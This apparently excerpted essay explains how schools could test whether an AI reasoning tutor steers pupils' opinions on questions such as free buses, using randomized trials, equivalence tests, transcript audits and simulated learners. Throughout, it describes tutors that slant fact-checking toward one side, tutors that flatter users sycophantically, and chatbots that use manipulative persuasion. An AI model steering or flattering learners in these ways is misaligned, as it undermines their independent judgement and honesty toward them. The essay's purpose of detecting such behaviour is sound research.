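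These corrections may well turn the class against free buses on average. If the pupils weighed what they were told, that would be influence but not steering, because the shift would come from the facts and from which side had got them wrong. It would be steering if the tutor checked supporters' claims more carefully than opponents'. Eight accurate corrections can't show whether it did, because the evidence would be in the mistakes it left uncorrected.

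Many factual claims are also less clear than these. Whether free buses cut traffic depends on the city and on what else changes at the same time. If a supporter writes that they always do and an opponent writes that they never do, the tutor should tell both that the evidence is mixed. A model with a slight leaning could easily call one claim false and the other an overstatement.

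## How can a tutor be tested for steering?

To find out whether a tutor steers its pupils, a school has to compare them with similar pupils who did the same work without the tutor. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of a reasoning tutor in schools, but researchers have tried most parts of the design.

### A trial on free buses and votes at 16

Suppose a group of schools wants to test a tutor on two contested questions, whether buses should be free and whether people should be able to vote at 16. Within each class, researchers randomly assign pupils to work on one of the questions with the tutor, with a human teacher, or by writing on their own, for the same length of time. The teachers should hold a mix of views so that the result doesn't depend on one person's slant.

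The groups should differ only in who or what helps them, but they can differ in other ways too. In the trial by Favero and colleagues, Maike typically took 18 seconds to reply and the simpler chatbot took 4. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued with a chatbot reported more mental effort than people who wrote an essay (7.0 against 6.4 on a nine-point scale).

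Pupils rate their stance from 0 to 10 before the session, straight after it, and six months later. The first survey should ask for the rating and little else. In the AIR experiment, Li and colleagues asked about certainty and opposing views only after the activity, because answering those questions could itself make people reflect.

Some pupils in a steering trial will miss the final test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI science tutor for GCSE pupils, in which 929 took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33% of its pupils and the tutored group lost 28%. Uneven losses like these can bias a steering trial if, for example, pupils who disliked the tutor's opinions are more likely to drop out.

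Researchers also need to measure reasoning separately, on an unrelated topic and without AI. A pupil might write about school uniforms for markers who don't know which group she was in. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that in the UK classroom trial of Google's LearnLM, the advantage of AI support appeared only when students faced a new challenge. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such a task. The students in *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) scored 81% of the usable range on a critical-thinking questionnaire before their course began, which left little room for improvement.

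Finally, the schools should report each topic separately. If the tutor raised support for free buses by 0.6 points and lowered support for votes at 16 by 0.6, the average change would be zero. In the AIR experiment, average agreement fell by 0.34 points on facial recognition and 0.33 on Medicaid work requirements but rose by 0.05 on broadcasting. The mean of the three is a fall of about 0.2, which differs substantially from each result. The schools should also report supporters and opponents separately, because a sycophantic tutor pushes them in opposite directions.

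### Why finding no shift doesn't show neutrality

Suppose the trial has 30 pupils in each group and the tutor pushes pupils an average of 0.3 points towards free buses. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, since some pupils move a lot and others not at all. An ordinary significance test would miss the push about nine times out of ten. The developer could then truthfully announce that the trial found no significant shift, but this would be almost no evidence against a push of that size.

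Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. Li and colleagues come close to this mistake when they infer from similar totals of opinion change that AIR does not systematically steer people, although they also warn that a carefully neutral AI could still do so subtly. Favero and colleagues avoid it by stating that a non-significant difference between Maike and the simpler chatbot is not evidence that the two are equivalent.

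### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers assume that the tutor does shift opinions by a worrying amount, then check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper medicine works as well as an existing one.

The schools first have to decide how large a shift would worry them. Suppose they choose 0.3 points, about a third of the average effect of chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues had told to persuade. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift of 0.3 or more in favour of free buses and the other to rule out a shift that large against them. Both tests must succeed, which researchers can check in practice by seeing whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the tutor and comparison groups lies between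 −0.3 and +0.3.

The table gives four imaginary results, again with a standard deviation of 2.

| Pupils per group | Difference found | 90% interval | What the schools can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 | Any average shift is smaller than 0.3 |
| 760 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | The tutor shifts opinions, perhaps by more than 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 | The tutor shifts opinions, but by less than 0.3 |
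| 30 | 0.05 | −0.80 to 0.90 | Almost nothing |

The top and bottom rows have the same observed difference, which is not statistically significant in either row. Only the larger trial is evidence that the tutor has little effect on the average.

Lakens gives a formula for the number of learners in each group, which assumes that the true shift is zero:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2² / 0.3² ≈ 760.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate that each one-sided test allows. The 1.282 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a tutor with no effect passes both tests. The 20% risk of failure is split evenly between the tests, and 1.282 corresponds to the 10% for each. The 2² is the assumed standard deviation squared, and 0.3 is the shift to rule out.

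With three groups, the trial needs about 2,280 pupils for each topic. If it lost pupils at the same rate as the GCSE trial, the schools would have to recruit nearly 3,300. To rule out a 0.3-point shift among supporters and among opponents separately, the trial would need 760 supporters and 760 opponents in each group.

The number of pupils needed in each group depends heavily on the assumptions. Ruling out a shift of 0.15 points would take four times as many, while a standard deviation of 1 would cut the number from 760 to 190. Asking several questions about free buses and averaging the answers could also lower it by removing some of the noise. Assigning whole classes to the tutor would raise it, because classmates tend to change in similar ways. With classes of 30 and an assumed correlation of 0.05 between classmates' changes, each group would need about 1,860 pupils.

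### What a few dozen students can show

Most classroom studies are far smaller than this. With 30 pupils per group, the same formula gives 80% power to rule out only shifts of 1.5 points or more, such as a drop from 7 to 5.5. Even the AIR experiment, with 1,173 adults, had only about 130 people for each combination of activity and policy. Groups of that size can rule out shifts of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, which is 0.7 points in the bus example.

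Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a limit use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. That is reasonable for a laboratory exploring a new theory but bad for a company testing its own product, because the fewer pupils it recruited, the more steering it could call negligible. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a later tutorial, covers several ways to choose the limit. For an AI tutor, teachers and parents who disagree about the topic could agree on the limit before anyone sees the data.

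Small studies are still worth running if their conclusions are modest. *Fluency Without Evidence* followed 19 students and could reliably detect only changes of about 0.67 standard deviations or more, so it describes its null results as uninformative about smaller changes. Results from small studies can also be combined. If 25 schools each put 30 pupils in every group and used the same question, scale and session, they would have 750 pupils per group in total. Lakens notes that combining studies is usually the only way to get enough people for very narrow limits.

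### Cheaper substitutes

Few developers will run a trial of this size every time they update a model. They can use quicker checks, but each one can miss some steering.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript audit | More objections, demands for evidence or corrections for one side | Whether pupils' opinions moved |
| Ratings of fairness | Pressure and obvious slant | Slant that users agree with or can't see |
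| Simulated learners | Broken instructions and large differences between tutors | How real pupils respond |

A transcript audit is the most useful of the three because it directly examines the tutor's choices. Auditors can count how often the tutor asks each side for evidence, and can include matched essays in the audit that argue for opposite conclusions. Favero and colleagues showed that careful coding is practical on a small scale. One person classified all 717 of the students' typed messages without knowing which chatbot each student had used, and a second person checked a sample.

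Auditors would probably need a language model to code thousands of conversations, and models code some features better than others. When Li and colleagues compared their model's scores with people's, the correlation was 0.74 for how well a message justified its claims but only 0.49 for how it treated counterarguments. The treatment of counterarguments is closer to what an audit of steering needs to measure. Even a perfect audit can't show how pupils reacted, and the counts of manipulative tactics in the study by Akbulut and colleagues had the same limitation.

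Ratings are even easier to collect, and both AIR and Sway did well on them. But people tend to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so a high fairness rating can be a result of sycophancy.

### 159 simulated young adults

Simulated learners are appealing because a developer can create hundreds of them in an afternoon. *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, shows both the appeal and the problem. Ekşi used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, to simulate 159 young adults with different levels of education, confidence and trust in AI. Each simulated adult discussed whether individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change.

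The same model also played the three discussion partners. The Steelman partner gave the strongest case against the persona's view, the Socratic partner asked questions without giving arguments, and the Neutral partner offered balanced information. The table gives the results for the 155 usable conversations.

| Partner | Average change in agreement (7-point scale) | Trust in partner (out of 5) | Sense of autonomy (out of 5) |
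|---|---|---|---|
| Steelman | −0.42 | 4.14 | 4.26 |
| Socratic | +1.06 | 4.10 | 4.20 |
| Neutral | +1.37 | 4.18 | 4.35 |

The personas' answers shifted most, on average, with the Neutral partner, which was supposed to be the baseline. Its information may have favoured lifestyle changes, or the personas might have drifted towards agreement whatever they heard. A group that simply answered the question twice would have helped to separate these explanations, but the pilot had none.

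Ekşi suggests that the Steelman partner may have provoked resistance rather than persuasion, but persuasion seems at least as likely. If most personas began by agreeing with the statement, as the thesis implies, the Steelman partner was mostly arguing against lifestyle changes, and successful persuasion would reduce agreement. To settle this, the analysis would need to separate personas who initially agreed from those who initially disagreed.

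The autonomy ratings were high and almost identical for partners whose personas moved in opposite directions, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have missed the movement. But the ratings may reflect the simulation more than the partners. In 110 of 118 written answers, the personas said in some way that the partner had helped them think, and Ekşi suspects that sycophancy explains the high trust.

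Ekşi presents the study as a pilot for an experiment with people, and it works as one. It showed that the three sets of instructions lead to different conversations, and that a quarter of the answers to open questions were missing, which is useful to know before recruiting participants. It can't show how far a Socratic tutor would shift a real eighteen-year-old's views. Running 10,000 personas wouldn't help, because it would only measure one model's behavior more precisely.

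Other research gives reason to distrust simulated opinions in particular. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), none of the models tested reproduced participants' starting stances, and their simulated changes of mind differed significantly from people's when they weren't given the real stances. Some models showed no significant difference once they were given them, but this doesn't prove they were equivalent to people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, cites work in which simulated partisans drifted towards the model's own biases even while playing opposing sides. A tutor built on the same model might share those biases, and the test would be unlikely to expose them.

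Adak and colleagues argue that a simulated student needs to match real students both in how it talks and in how it changes after different tutor actions. A steering test depends on this second kind of realism. Until developers have checked for it against real pupils, they should use simulated students only to find faults in a tutor, never to certify that it is neutral.

### Did the pupil have a reason?

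If the trial shows a shift of 0.8 points, the schools will know that the tutor influenced pupils but not whether it steered them. Three further checks can help the schools find out.

Researchers can ask each pupil who changed her mind why she did. "I hadn't thought about who would replace the fares" is a reason, while "the tutor seemed to know a lot" is not. But people can invent reasons, as the Swedish participants did when they defended moral views they had never expressed. So researchers should compare each pupil's answer with the reasons she wrote down at the start and with the transcript, and check that any fact she relies on is true.

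They can also ask her to write the best case against her new view. People who hold the opposing view should judge it, because she may think she understands them when she doesn't. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version, the "ideological Turing test", in which judges try to tell imitators from real believers. Researchers more often use self-ratings. AIR users rated their understanding of the other side's reasons 0.17 standard deviations higher than solo writers rated theirs, but nobody tested whether the ratings were accurate.

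The last check is for researchers to show pupils the arguments that the tutor left out. The pupil who moved from 7 to 4 had heard only the case against free buses. If she returns to 7 after hearing the other side, the tutor's selection probably produced the change. If she stays at 4 and can explain why the new arguments don't outweigh the old, she has better grounds for her view. Her explanation matters more than her rating, because a stubborn pupil would also stay at 4, and giving up a view after a good rebuttal is sound reasoning.

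No validated test appears to combine these checks. The nearest established measure is the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for political debate that Li and colleagues adapted to score their group discussions. A pupil could do well on it while arguing fluently from a one-sided set of facts.

Researchers can test for steering more directly by varying the tutor's choices. They could have the tutor begin with cost for a randomly chosen half of the pupils and with poverty for the other half, and keep everything else the same. If the two halves end up with different average stances, the tutor's choice of opening influenced those stances, however good each pupil's reasons sound. This comparison also needs hundreds of pupils in each half.

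### Does AI change judgement for good?

A tutor could change how a pupil forms opinions in general, for better or worse, without changing her view of free buses. Whether AI does this is disputed. In Illingworth and Austin (2026), *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?*, Sam Illingworth argues that people have worried too much about how AI affects jobs and output, and too little about how it affects the person making the decisions. He draws on interviews with 22 healthcare and military professionals, which suggested, for instance, that the more often a machine is right, the less people argue with it.

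Tina Austin, who studies AI and human thinking at the University of California, Los Angeles, replies that the interviews offer only hypotheses. The study had no experiment, control group or measurements over time. According to the article, no study has yet shown that AI causes lasting changes in a learner's judgement.

Austin is right about the evidence. Part of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured lasted a month, but it was an effect on particular opinions. A changed opinion about one policy doesn't show that someone has become better or worse at judging the next one. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring, because hardly anyone has looked for long enough. Austin says she is now working on studies that follow learners over time.

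Illingworth and Austin would both have learners form a judgement before consulting AI. Illingworth also recommends that learners ask the AI to argue against them, but Austin doubts that this protects anyone's judgement, because if the model supplies the answer, the objection and the rebuttal, the learner can simply watch. A trial could test this by comparing pupils who write their own rebuttals with pupils who read the tutor's.

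The six-month follow-up is the natural time to test for a change in judgement. Researchers could give every pupil a short article on an unfamiliar policy, with the main argument for one side removed, and ask what they would want to know before deciding. If pupils who had used the tutor noticed the gap more often than those who had written alone, they would have kept a more general skill, not just an opinion about buses. If they noticed it less often, the schools would have reason to worry even if the tutor had never changed anyone's opinion.
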